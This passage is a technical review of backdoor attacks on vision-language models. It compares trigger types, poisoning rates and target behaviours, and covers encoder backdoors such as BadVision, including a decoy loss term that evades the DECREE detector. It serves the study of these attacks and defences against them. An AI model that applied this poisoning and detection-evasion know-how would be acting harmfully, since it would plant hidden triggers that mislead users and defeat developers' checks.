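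The second loss also explains less than half of TrojVLM's lead over BadNet. On Flickr8k, BadNet scored 101.5 and TrojVLM without the second loss scored 108.4. Both are patch attacks, so this 6.9-point gap must come from some difference in the set-up, such as the patch, the target text or the training details. For method transfer, the result without the second loss matters more than the improvement from adding it, because it shows that a patch, an inserted phrase and ordinary next-token training are enough to backdoor BLIP-2 and keep most of the caption.

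### How much of the image the trigger needs

Larger patches had a much higher ASR. On Flickr8k, the ASR was 66.4% with a 5×5 patch, 83.1% with a 10×10 patch, 97.9% with the standard 20×20 patch and 100% with a 30×30 patch. On OK-VQA, it rose similarly, from 60.2% to 99.5%.

The captions were also slightly worse with small patches. CIDEr was 106.2 at 5 pixels and 115.0 at 30. A model that misses the trigger should write a normal caption, so the lower score may come from the scoring method. If the model writes a garbled version of the phrase, the exact search counts it as a failure, and the deletion step leaves the garbled words in the caption, which lowers CIDEr. The reported figures don't separate garbled phrases from normal captions.

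Other settings mattered less. Lowering the poisoning rate from 10% to 5% reduced the ASR on Flickr8k only to 97.3%, though CIDEr fell to 109.1. Increasing the rate to 30% raised the ASR to 99.2%. The attack worked with the trigger in any of the four corners, at the centre or at a random position, with captioning ASRs from 97.9% to 99.9%. Plain black, white and red patches worked, as did barely visible noise patches.

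In another test, Lyu and colleagues investigated where the model gets the phrase. BLIP-2's encoder represents an image as a few hundred vectors, most of them tied to a particular square of the picture. They kept only the 1% of vectors that contained the trigger, set the rest to zero and had the model generate text. The ASR remained high. In their example, the model wrote the attacker's sentence followed by "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". With every vector set to zero, it wrote only the description of the man.

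The man is evidently a default caption that the model produces when it receives no visual information. The phrase depends on the trigger, and two or three vectors are enough to produce it without the rest of the scene. This is consistent with the good caption scores, because the other vectors can still encode the picture. It would also be useful to zero only the trigger's vectors. If that removed the phrase and left the rest of the caption intact, those vectors would be necessary as well as sufficient.

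### The same patch with a lower success rate

BadNet did noticeably worse in later experiments by Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025). In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, they proposed an attack triggered by an ordinary object, such as a dog, and retrained the older attacks on BLIP-2 for comparison. The table compares the resulting ASRs with those from the two earlier studies.

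| Attack | Study | Flickr8k (%) | Flickr30k (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Lyu and colleagues (TrojVLM) | 98.0 | 100.0 | – |
| BadNet | Lyu and colleagues (VLOOD) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| BadNet | Shen and colleagues | 70.9 | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| Blended | Lyu and colleagues (TrojVLM) | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Blended | Lyu and colleagues (VLOOD) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | Shen and colleagues | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

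Only the ASRs can be compared in this way. Shen and colleagues measured caption quality on clean images, so their CIDEr of 114.3 for BadNet on Flickr8k isn't comparable to TrojVLM's 114.3, which was measured on triggered images. Their clean model scored 119.7, so the backdoor lowered caption quality on clean images only slightly.

Several settings differ between the studies. Shen and colleagues describe BadNet's trigger as a white 20×20 patch in the bottom right corner, and their target text is "bad model with backdoor injection". The trigger's position probably doesn't explain the gap, since TrojVLM had an ASR of 99.9% with its trigger in the same corner. The choice of checkpoint doesn't explain it either, because Shen and colleagues evaluated BLIP-2 after every pass through the data and kept the version with the best ASR, which should have helped BadNet.

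The amount of training may better explain why BadNet's ASR varies across datasets. Training used batches of 96 examples, with ten passes through Flickr8k's 30,000 image-caption pairs, ten through Flickr30k's 145,000 and five through COCO's 566,747. This gives roughly 3,100, 15,000 and 30,000 updates, and BadNet's ASR rises in the same order. On Flickr8k, the learning rate was warming up for the first 1,000 updates, about a third of the run. OK-VQA had even fewer updates, around 1,400, and BadNet reached only 72.9% on it. A small patch may take longer to learn than a pattern that covers the whole image, which would explain why Blended reached 100% regardless of the number of updates.

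Their results on LLaVA-1.5 complicate this explanation. BadNet's ASR fell as the data set grew, from 99.6% on Flickr8k to 81.8% on Flickr30k and 55.5% on COCO. They trained LLaVA with a much higher learning rate and used the final checkpoint, so the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable, but more data doesn't always make the patch more effective. The poisoning rate may also be a factor. They used 1% for their own attack and say only that the baselines follow their original settings.

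More recent experiments did not have this problem with LLaVA-1.5. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained only the connector and tested on COCO. Without a defence, the ASR was 99.4% for BadNet, 95.4% for Blended and 93.5% for TrojVLM. On the newer Qwen3-VL, the figures were 99.3%, 91.7% and 97.4%. However, their target for BadNet and Blended replaces the whole response, which is easier to achieve. The gap between 55.5% and 99.4% for "BadNet" on the same model and data set may therefore be due more to the target and the training than to the patch.

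## One benchmark, five kinds of target behaviour

The experiments with a BadNets patch on LLaVA-1.5 differ in several ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters. *BackdoorVLM*, released in November 2025, is more useful here because it varies the trigger and the target while keeping the models and the clean training data the same. It tests 12 ways of poisoning the data and five kinds of target behaviour.

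One of the two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, joins a CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna language model through a two-layer projection. The other, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is newer and answered questions better before any poisoning, with a VQA score of 83.1 against LLaVA's 76.7. In the main experiments, the team froze the image encoder and trained the language model and the connector between them. The clean training set has 20,000 examples, so adding 200 poisoned ones gives a poisoning rate of about 1%, and adding 1,000 gives about 5%. At the lower rate, LLaVA trained for a little over 300 batches, and each batch of 128 contained one or two poisoned examples.

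### What counts as success

| Category | What the attacker wants | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | One fixed sentence of refusal | The response matches the sentence exactly |
| Malicious injection | A fixed phrase after the normal response | The response ends with exactly that phrase |
| Concept substitution | "banana" in place of "car" | The response to a question about a car has "banana" where "car" should be |
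| Perceptual hijack | A description of the *Mona Lisa* instead of the user's picture | The response contains the target picture's main concept |
| Jailbreak | Compliance with a request that the model should refuse | The response opens with fixed words of agreement |

For concept substitution, the team used GPT-4o to write questions whose answers should name the object. They also kept unaltered examples about cars in the training data so the model would not call every car a banana. The other categories need less care because their target text has little or nothing to do with the user's picture.

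The injection test ignores everything before the attacker's phrase, and the benchmark computes its CIDEr and VQA scores on clean images. A model could therefore get a perfect injection score on this benchmark even if, like the Blended version of BLIP-2, it wrote the phrase and hardly any caption.

### A patch that fails at 1% and works at 5%

At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the results of the classic image triggers varied widely. On LLaVA, with refusal as the target, the patch had an ASR of 0.0% and the Blended trigger had 97.3%. The patch and the SIG wave did not exceed 32.3% on LLaVA for any target. The table gives the ASRs on Qwen, with a combined trigger in the last row for comparison.

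| Trigger on Qwen2.5-VL, about 1% poisoning | Refusal (%) | Injection (%) | Concept substitution (%) | Perceptual hijack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 5.2 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 3.0 |
| SIG wave | 14.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.5 |
| Blended | 64.3 | 29.9 | 36.3 | 72.2 |
| Noise patch and a trigger word | 100.0 | 99.9 | 38.8 | 98.5 |

The team suggests that Blended does better because it covers the whole image, so the model can respond to any part of it. Their direct evidence is a set of Grad-CAM heat maps for two photographs, in which attention concentrates on the patch but spreads out under the blended picture. The maps show which parts of an image the trained models respond to, but this doesn't establish that a larger trigger is easier to learn. The wave is a counterexample, since it also covers every pixel and did little better than the patch.

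Signal strength doesn't obviously explain the difference either. A blend ratio of 0.2 can change a pixel by up to 51 on a 0–255 scale, and the wave by up to 40. The team attributes the wave's failure to the models' robustness to frequency patterns. However, at 5% poisoning the wave reached 98.8% for refusal and 99.8% for injection on LLaVA, so 800 more examples were enough to overcome any such robustness. One untested possibility is that the frozen encoder already represents a cartoon cat as something in the picture but treats faint bands of brightness much like a change of lighting.

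The patch recovered in the same way. At 5% poisoning, with the same parts of LLaVA trained, its ASR for refusal rose from 0.0% to 99.3%. This largely reconciles the benchmark with the near-perfect patch attacks on BLIP-2, which used a poisoning rate of about 10%.

The rate can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with a 30×30 patch in the upper left corner, training only the connector on 3,000 examples. They poisoned half of the examples by default, but the supplement also gives results at lower rates.

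| Experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Patch position | Poisoned examples | Approximate rate | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM*, refusal | Random | 200 of 20,200 | 1% | 0.0 |
| *BackdoorVLM*, refusal | Random | 1,000 of 21,000 | 5% | 99.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed phrase | Upper left | 3 of 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fixed phrase | Upper left | 30 of 3,000 | 1% | 100.0 |

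A patch worked with 30 poisoned examples in one experiment and failed with 200 in the other, so neither the poisoning rate nor the number of examples determines whether a patch will work. Position may matter, because a patch that stays in one corner always alters the same few of the encoder's vectors, whereas the model has to recognise a moving patch among different neighbours each time. A randomly placed patch did work on BLIP-2, but with far more poison. The two experiments also differ in the task and in which parts of the model were trained, and nobody has varied position alone at a poisoning rate of 1%.

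Zhang and colleagues' results also rank the triggers in the opposite order from the benchmark. At 1%, their Blended trigger had an ASR of 87.5% and the patch had 100%, so a wide trigger isn't always easier to learn than a small one.

The length of training also matters. *BackdoorVLM* extended some of the runs at 1% from two passes through the data to as many as five, and the patch's ASR rose quickly over the first few. Five passes were enough for fixed-text targets, but the patch remained unreliable for concept substitution and perceptual hijack.

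Newer models show no sign of being more resistant, though the evidence comes from much heavier poisoning. Zhang and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-VL in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the patch and the Blended trigger reached 100% ASR on all of them, apparently with half of the training examples poisoned. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, which also covers Qwen3-VL, uses a poisoning rate for each attack chosen to make it strong enough to test defences. That makes sense for the paper's purpose, but it means that near-perfect ASRs in such papers partly result from the chosen rate.

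Neither study repeats the benchmark's comparison of targets, since each uses a single target phrase. The benchmark's attacks aim at the final answer, according to *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Many recent models write out their reasoning first, and a trigger might corrupt that reasoning instead, which the benchmark does not cover.

### The same trigger with a harder target

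On LLaVA at 1% poisoning, Blended had an ASR of 97.3% for refusal but only 70.2% for concept substitution. The trigger and the model are the same in both cases, and LLaVA can evidently learn to recognise the blended picture, so the target behaviour must account for most of the gap. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% narrowed the gap only a little, with ASRs of 99.4% and 77.8%.

The team's explanation is that concept substitution requires a finer association between the image and the caption. This is plausible, but none of their experiments isolates it, and the way a model generates text suggests a simpler explanation. For a refusal, the trigger only has to change the first word or two. After that, the model reproduces a sentence that was identical in every poisoned example. For a substitution, the model has to generate a normal caption until it reaches the car and then output "banana", even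 though the preceding words ("parked at the kerb is a red") make a vehicle more likely.

The training data also makes the refusal easier to learn. The model learns the attack from every word of a refusal, while a substituted caption differs from the true one by only a word or so. The unaltered examples about cars also work against the substitution. Replacing cars with vans instead of bananas would help distinguish between these explanations, because "van" fits the surrounding words and "banana" doesn't.

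Substitution isn't always the hardest target. On Qwen, Blended reached 36.3% for substitution but only 29.9% for injection, where the model has to keep writing after finishing its answer. Blended also did better at the perceptual hijack (72.2%) than at refusal (64.3%). The ranking of targets therefore depends on the model, and probably also on how strict each test is.

The substitution scores make weak triggers look more effective than they are. With the patch, Qwen wrote "banana" in 19.9% of triggered responses, the patch's best result outside the jailbreak category. It also wrote it in 7.9% of responses to clean images, so the trigger added only 12 percentage points. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes a mechanism that could explain the clean-image responses. Backdoor training raises the model's score for the attacker's word, even when the image has no trigger and the word doesn't fit it, which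 makes the word a leading candidate. The jailbreak scores need the same correction, since the patch scored 37.2% on Qwen, but the same model scored 15.4% without the trigger.

Shadowcast, which works differently from the other attacks, had an ASR of 0.0% for substitution on Qwen. The attacker makes changes to pictures of bananas that people don't notice but that cause the encoder to represent them as cars. The pictures keep their captions about bananas, so the model is meant to learn to describe cars as bananas. An ordinary car then acts as the trigger.

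The team points out that Shadowcast was designed for similar concepts, and that a car and a banana have little in common. They didn't test a closer pair, so this explanation remains a conjecture. The unaltered examples about cars may also have weakened the attack. In the other attacks, such examples train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, but in a Shadowcast run they would contradict the attack, since every car is supposed to set it off. The paper doesn't make clear whether the Shadowcast runs included these examples.

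### Why the word wins over the picture

Text triggers were much more reliable than image triggers. The simplest is the made-up word "BadMagic", inserted at a random position in the user's instruction. Another is an irrelevant sentence about a film, added at the end. The team reports near-perfect ASRs for text triggers on every target, but in their own results, one text trigger on Qwen reached only 18.2% for concept substitution. Without the trigger, the model wrote "banana" in 8.1% of responses.

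When the team combined a word with a patch as the trigger, the models mostly ignored the patch. With refusal as the target behaviour, the word alone had an ASR of 100.0% on LLaVA and 99.8% on Qwen, while the patch alone had 0.0% on both. Walmer and colleagues found the same failure in older VQA models trained without single-trigger examples.

For each poisoned example, *BackdoorVLM* then added one example with only the word and one with only the image trigger, both with the normal response. The table shows how this affected refusal for two attacks. The first pairs "BadMagic" with the random-noise patch. The second, VL-Trojan, uses a patch that the attacker optimises to produce a distinctive response in the encoder.

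| Model and attack | Single-trigger examples | Word alone (%) | Patch alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, noise patch | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA, noise patch | Yes | 79.1 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA, VL-Trojan | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA, VL-Trojan | Yes | 9.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen, noise patch | No | 99.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, noise patch | Yes | 9.8 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
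| Qwen, VL-Trojan | No | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, VL-Trojan | Yes | 5.8 | 0.0 | 98.4 |

The team concludes that text still dominates, because the word alone has more effect than the patch alone. They also describe getting combined backdoors to use the image as an open problem. That seems too strong for at least three of these four cases, since the patch raises the ASR from under 10% to over 93%. LLaVA with the noise patch was the only case where the model still did not use the image.

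Qwen's result with the noise patch shows that it can learn to detect the patch from about 200 poisoned examples, provided that it also sees examples where the patch is all that differs between a refusal and a normal answer. When the same kind of patch was the only trigger, also at 1% poisoning, its ASR for refusal was just 5.2%. Fan and colleagues got a similar benefit on much older captioners by pairing every poisoned image with its clean original. The experiments clearly show that the models rely more on text triggers, but this does not mean they cannot learn visual ones.

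One likely reason for the preference is that, as in those older VQA models, the word arrives unchanged, while the patch must first pass through a frozen image network.

The team also retested the dual-key attack. They kept the word "consider" but optimised the patch so that CLIP would represent it much like the phrase "a photo of a banana", or like the *Mona Lisa* for the hijack. With single-trigger examples, the hijack on Qwen had an ASR of 95.7% with both triggers, 3.1% with the word alone and 0.9% with the patch alone. This is close to what Walmer and colleagues achieved on models with a fixed list of answers, so the method transfers to a model that writes free text. The hijack was much less precise on LLaVA, with an ASR of 55.5% with both triggers and 43.4% with the word alone.

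For concept substitution, the dual-key attack reached only 33.9% on Qwen and 24.7% on LLaVA. A patch that resembles a banana to CLIP apparently isn't enough to make the model write "banana", at least with so little poisoned data and the patch at the centre of the image instead of on the car.

### Which part of the model learns the backdoor

To find out where a backdoor can be learned, the team trained different parts of the model on the same poisoned data, with the patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. Some runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them.

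| Parts trained | Refusal (%) | Injection (%) | Concept substitution (%) | Perceptual hijack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8 | 86.8 | 41.4 | 85.6 |
| Language model | 99.6 | 91.6 | 64.0 | 45.7 |
| Language model and connector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| Everything | 99.9 | 100.0 | 77.1 | 98.4 |
| Language model and connector, LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| Everything, LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 |

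The refusal attack works whichever part of the model the attacker trains. Even an encoder trained alone can learn to turn the patch into vectors that make an unmodified language model output a fixed sentence that nothing else in the input calls for. A defender who checks only the language model's weights would then find nothing wrong.

The paper says that success rises for every target as training extends from the encoder to the language model and connector. The table contradicts this for the perceptual hijack, where training the encoder alone achieved 85.6% success and training the language model and connector achieved only 59.5%. The hijack is the only target that requires the model to describe a different picture. A trained encoder can produce vectors like those of the *Mona Lisa*, which the language model then describes as it would any portrait. With a frozen encoder, the language model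 still receives an accurate representation of the user's photograph and has to learn to ignore it.

Concept substitution shows the opposite pattern, with 41.4% for the encoder and about 64% for the language model. The team infers that precise changes of meaning are hard to make through the encoder alone, and this direct comparison supports that inference. Smaller differences in the table call for caution, because the same patch scored six or seven points higher in a separate comparison of triggers at 5%, apparently with the language model and connector trained. There it reached 71.7% for substitution and 65.4% for the hijack.

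Training everything with LoRA (last row) gave the best or equal best result for three targets but the worst for substitution. That model also wrote "banana" for 12.8% of clean pictures of cars, so it had partly learned to produce the word but not to limit it to images with the trigger. BadToken, an attack that adds extra losses to this kind of LoRA training, did no better. Its ASR for substitution was 25.7%, and the same measure on clean images was 20.3%.

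The team also retested BadVision, an attack designed to plant a backdoor in the encoder without using the rest of the VLM. Its ASR for the hijack was 52.7%, well below the 85.6% from training the encoder on poisoned responses. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because BadVision used its own published training settings while the other method used the benchmark's. BadVision also trains without the language model's responses, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which VLM will use the encoder but puts the attack at a disadvantage in this test.

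### Why poisoned models get better caption scores

Fine-tuning on poisoned data raised LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO captions from 106.1 to about 126, probably because it changed the format and style of the responses. The same change probably explains Qwen's much larger jump.

BadVision changes only the encoder and never trains on written responses. In the retest, its model scored 105.4, almost the same as the original. Training only the encoder on the benchmark's images and responses raised the score to between 121 and 123. Both methods leave the language model's weights untouched, so the rise seems to come from training on the responses. This fits the explanation about style, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

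The rise in scores can hide damage from the backdoor. The benchmark's "clean" baseline is the original model before any fine-tuning, which scored 106.1, so almost every backdoored model looks improved. At 5% poisoning with refusal as the target, the Blended model scored 130.0 and the patch model 121.5. If a clean model with the same fine-tuning scored 130, the patch would have lowered the score by 8.5 points, but the published comparison would still show a gain of 15.4.

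BadToken shows how misleading this can be. With refusal as the target, its CIDEr was 112.0, almost six points above the original model's, while its VQA score was 65.6, about 11 points below. The same kind of LoRA training without BadToken's extra losses gave a CIDEr of 119.4 and a VQA score of 72.4, so those losses account for part of the damage. Training another LoRA model on only the 20,000 clean examples would show how much of the rest comes from the poison.

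## Captioners that reuse a backdoored vision encoder

In most of the attacks covered so far, the attacker trains part of the captioner on false text or supplies the captions it learns from. An inherited backdoor is already in the vision encoder when the VLM's developer downloads it.

Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this route with their BadVision attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. They attacked the encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two VLMs whose developers kept the encoder frozen throughout training.

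### What a shifted vector does to a classifier

An encoder backdoor moves the vectors of images that contain the trigger towards a target, which can be one image or a whole class. The attacker also trains the encoder to leave the vectors of ordinary images unchanged.

BadEncoder, an attack from 2022, backdoors classifiers through an encoder they reuse. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a study of backdoor detection for encoders, uses a version of it as a test case. The attacker trains an encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the trigger is a white 10×10-pixel patch in the lower right corner. Someone else then trains a classifier on top of this encoder with clean photographs of house numbers. The classifier learns which vectors belong to the label "1", and the encoder produces such vectors for any picture with the patch.

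A small change to a picture's vector can change a classifier's output, because the classifier only picks the closest class. CLIP, for example, can classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 to that caption and 0.22 to "a photo of a banana". Raising the banana similarity by 0.07 changes the label, even if the vector still mostly represents a dog.

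Some attacks on CLIP achieve this by poisoning its training data, pairing triggered images with captions of the target class. BadCLIP, a recent example, had an ASR of 98.2% on the ten-class data set STL-10 in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026, *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*).

Liu and Zhang tested whether BadCLIP and an older poisoning attack make an encoder embed triggered pictures close to one particular target picture. The average cosine similarity rose by at most 0.033, from 0.232 to 0.265. They concluded that this kind of poisoning can't make a captioner describe a chosen picture. However, they didn't generate any captions from these encoders, so a captioner might still start mentioning the target class.

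### How the same shift becomes a sentence

A captioner uses far more of the encoder's output than a classifier does. LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 vectors per picture to its connector, according to *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). An attacker who wants the captioner to fully describe a different scene has to control most of that information.

Write $f$ for the clean encoder, $f'$ for the backdoored one, $\delta$ for the trigger and $I_{\text{tar}}$ for the target picture. If the attack works, $f'(I+\delta)$ is close to $f(I_{\text{tar}})$. The connector and the language model have no other access to the picture, so for any prompt $x$ and any text $y$,

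$$p(y \mid x, f'(I+\delta)) \approx p(y \mid x, f(I_{\text{tar}})).$$

The language model therefore captions the image much as it would caption the target picture. The attacker doesn't train it to produce any text. Its caption is fluent because the vectors it receives resemble those of an ordinary picture, whereas an inserted phrase interrupts the sentence.

In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, LLaVA correctly describes a white and purple bus at a bus stop. With the trigger, it describes a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the *Mona Lisa*, in a museum. LLaVA gives exactly the same sentence for every triggered picture in their captioning examples. The formula predicts this when the prompt is the same and the vectors are nearly identical, although nobody trained the model to write that sentence. MiniGPT-4's captions of its target, a cat on a rug, vary a little. The cat sits in some captions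 and lies down in others, and in one it wears a collar.

The difference from a fixed phrase is clearer when the user asks questions, because the attacker doesn't have to anticipate them. In another example, the picture shows vehicles waiting at a red light and the target image shows a tree-lined road. The backdoored LLaVA says that the driver can keep going and gives the tree-lined road as the reason. When asked about turning left, it says this is safe because the road is clear.

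Liu and Zhang also tried an untargeted attack, which pushes the vectors of triggered images away from their correct values. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO fell from 95.6 on clean images to 2.4 on triggered ones. Some captions were still fluent, but one read only "The image." and one answer was a run of repeated capital letters. Damaged vectors can therefore ruin a caption without producing a believable false one, which probably requires vectors that resemble those of a real image.

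### How BadVision changes the encoder

BadVision has two stages. In the first, Liu and Zhang leave the encoder alone and optimise the trigger, a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. They adjust it until the clean encoder's vectors for triggered pictures move towards those of the target. In the second stage they fix the pattern and fine-tune the encoder on 5,000 photographs, minimising

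$$L = -\cos\big(f'(I+\delta), f(I_{\text{tar}})\big) - \cos\big(f'(I), f(I)\big) - \cos\big(f'(I+\eta), f(I+\eta)\big),$$

averaged over the photographs.

The first term pulls triggered pictures toward the target, and the second preserves the vectors of ordinary pictures. The third is meant to evade detection. Training searches for a decoy pattern $\eta$, a perturbation that makes the vectors of different pictures alike, and the encoder learns to encode pictures with the decoy as the clean encoder would.

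They optimise the trigger first because the encoder then needs less change. A white patch like BadEncoder's has no natural connection with the target, so the association must come entirely from altered weights. In their tests on CLIP, the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target was 0.85 with the full method and 0.66 without an optimised trigger.

### A working backdoor and a broken encoder

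LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 uses the EVA encoder. Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the target's main concept, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The table shows CIDEr and ASR on COCO, and accuracy on VQAv2.

| Model | Encoder | CIDEr, clean images | CIDEr, triggered | ASR (%) | VQAv2, clean images | VQAv2, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
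| LLaVA-1.5 | Original | 91.2 | – | – | 78.5 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BadEncoder | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2 | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BadVision | 86.6 | 1.6 | 100 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 74.0 | – | – | 26.8 | – |
| MiniGPT-4 | BadEncoder | 69.0 | 1.8 | 99 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BadVision | 70.0 | 5.2 | 99 | 29.0 | 25.6 |

BadVision worked on both models. It lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean COCO images by about 5% but barely affected its performance on VQA, where answers depend less on the image.

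The triggered VQA scores look high for a model describing the wrong picture. More than a third of the questions in VQAv2 and GQA, another question set, have yes-or-no answers, and LLaVA got 54% of those right, which is close to chance. On open-ended questions its accuracy was 14.7%. MiniGPT-4 did so poorly to begin with that its small drop is little help in judging the attack.

In a third kind of test, POPE, the model must say whether a named object is in the picture. With the trigger, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 83.7 or higher to 1.2 on all three versions. An F1 score that low means LLaVA almost never gave a correct "yes", which would make sense if it were answering about a portrait.

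BadEncoder worked about as well as BadVision on MiniGPT-4 but severely degraded LLaVA's performance, even on clean pictures. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, the smaller encoder, lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor and keep its normal function, but they didn't test this by varying the encoder's size. LLaVA's connector was trained on the original CLIP's vectors. On clean pictures, the vectors from BadEncoder's version of CLIP had an average similarity of only 0.55 to the original ones, compared with 0.95 for BadVision's.

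Similarity to the target is a poor predictor of what the captioner will write. On COCO, BadEncoder gave triggered pictures a similarity of 0.588 with the target, but its ASR was only 2%. An optimised pattern used with the unmodified CLIP encoder reached a lower similarity, 0.548, but had an ASR of 21%. A likely reason is that the clean encoder still produced vectors that the connector could use.

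That pattern is also a useful control because it shows how much an attacker can achieve without a backdoor. Its ASR was between 10% and 53% across five data sets, so the backdoor adds a good deal to the perturbation's effect. The 53% was for photographs taken by blind people. It is hard to reconcile with Liu and Zhang's report that the same attack lowered CIDEr on that data set only from 83.2 to 81.0. If half the captions had described the target, the score should have fallen by roughly half.

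The strongest evidence that VLMs inherit an encoder's backdoor comes from Liu and Zhang's test on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. They gave it the same backdoored encoder as the smaller model, and the ASR was again 100%, even though the larger model has its own connector and language model. ImgTroj, which poisons the VLM's training data, had to be repeated for the larger model, and its ASR fell from 86.3% to 65.7%. Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, took 8 hours of computation, against 1.5 for ImgTroj on the smaller model, but the attacker runs it only once for all VLMs that use the encoder.

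Other researchers may not be able to reproduce the near-perfect figures, since *BackdoorVLM* measured only 52.7% in its retest. Liu and Zhang also warn that editing or compressing a picture as it circulates online may destroy the faint trigger.

They describe no training of the connectors, so they seem to have put the altered encoders into finished VLMs. A developer who trained a new connector on a BadVision encoder would probably inherit the backdoor too, because the connector would learn to interpret the encoder's vectors for clean pictures, including portraits and cats. Retraining the connector might also restore some of LLaVA's performance with BadEncoder, if the altered vectors still contain enough information about the picture. They tested neither case.

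### A baseline that scored zero

Lyu and colleagues also tried BadEncoder on BLIP-2 in their TrojVLM experiments. On triggered Flickr8k images, its ASR was 0.000 and its CIDEr was 0.0. A fully successful attack could have received the same scores, so they don't show that encoder backdoors fail to transfer to captioners.

The ASR counted captions that contained an exact target phrase. BadEncoder moves vectors towards a target input and has no target phrase, so even a perfect backdoor would have failed this test. The CIDEr score doesn't show whether the attack worked either. A description of the *Mona Lisa* has almost nothing in common with human captions of a dog on a beach, and BadVision's successful attacks on LLaVA scored between 0.6 and 1.8.

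The VQA results on clean images are more informative.

| Data set | Original BLIP-2, clean images | BadEncoder, clean images | BadEncoder, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 45.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| VQAv2 | 66.1 | 22.8 | 23.7 |

The model lost most of its ability on ordinary pictures, and the trigger made almost no further difference. A working backdoor would have left the clean scores near those of the original model. Most likely, the encoder no longer matched the connector or had lost the visual information altogether. LLaVA showed the same pattern with BadEncoder. In that case, Liu and Zhang's test could have detected a successful attack, but it measured a success rate of only 2%.

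This remains an inference, because Lyu and colleagues don't say how they built the baseline, which target they used or whether they retrained the connector on the altered encoder. The vectors may even have carried a working backdoor that the connector couldn't pass on. They also don't report the baseline's captioning scores on clean images, which would have been the most direct check.

The result is even weaker evidence about BadEncoder as a method, since BadEncoder reached 99% on MiniGPT-4. BLIP-2 is available with either a CLIP or an EVA encoder, and Lyu and colleagues don't specify which one they used. If they used EVA, the type of encoder can't explain why the attack failed on BLIP-2 and worked on MiniGPT-4.

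### Checking an encoder before reusing it

A VLM developer would want to find a backdoor in the encoder before building on it. Detection methods that try each label in turn don't apply, because an encoder has no labels. Backdoor training has a side effect, however, which is that a small pattern can make the encoder give nearly the same vectors to different pictures. DECREE, a detector designed for encoders, searches for such a pattern. A clean encoder should need a large one, so DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern's size is less than a tenth of the maximum possible.

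DECREE detected BadEncoder in both CLIP and EVA. It missed BadVision in both, with values of 0.220 for CLIP, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223, and 0.498 for EVA. BadVision's training includes a decoy to evade this detection. When Liu and Zhang left out the decoy, the value for CLIP was 0.051, so DECREE would have caught it. Replacing the decoy with random noise raised the value only to 0.093. Evasion also depended on having enough data. With only 500 to 3,000 photographs, they couldn't get both a strong backdoor and a value above 0.1.

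They tested only one detector, DECREE, and designed the decoy to defeat the kind of search it uses. A detector that looks for a different side effect might do better.

Testing the finished VLM on clean pictures would expose a broken encoder like the one BadEncoder produced for LLaVA. It would probably miss BadVision, because a developer is unlikely to notice a 5% loss in CIDEr without building a second VLM on the official encoder to compare. If someone offers what they say is an exact copy of an official encoder, comparing the files is simpler and more reliable. That doesn't help with an encoder that a third party has openly fine-tuned, because its weights should differ anyway. Liu and Zhang advise using certified sources where possible.

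Two other recent methods inspect CLIP models before deployment. One, described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Assimilation Matters*, searches the text encoder for hidden trigger words. They found that a trigger word makes the vectors of all the words in a prompt unusually alike, so their detector looks for an artificial word vector that has this effect. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, it reached an F1 score of 89.9%, and one scan took about five minutes.

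The search also found such vectors in OpenAI's official CLIP, which nobody is known to have backdoored, so the detector needs a further test to separate natural weaknesses from planted ones. Even a perfect version would help little against BadVision. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder and generates text with a separate language model, so a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder wouldn't affect its captions. Wang and colleagues measured detection and used an image generator to illustrate what they had recovered, but they didn't test any captioners.

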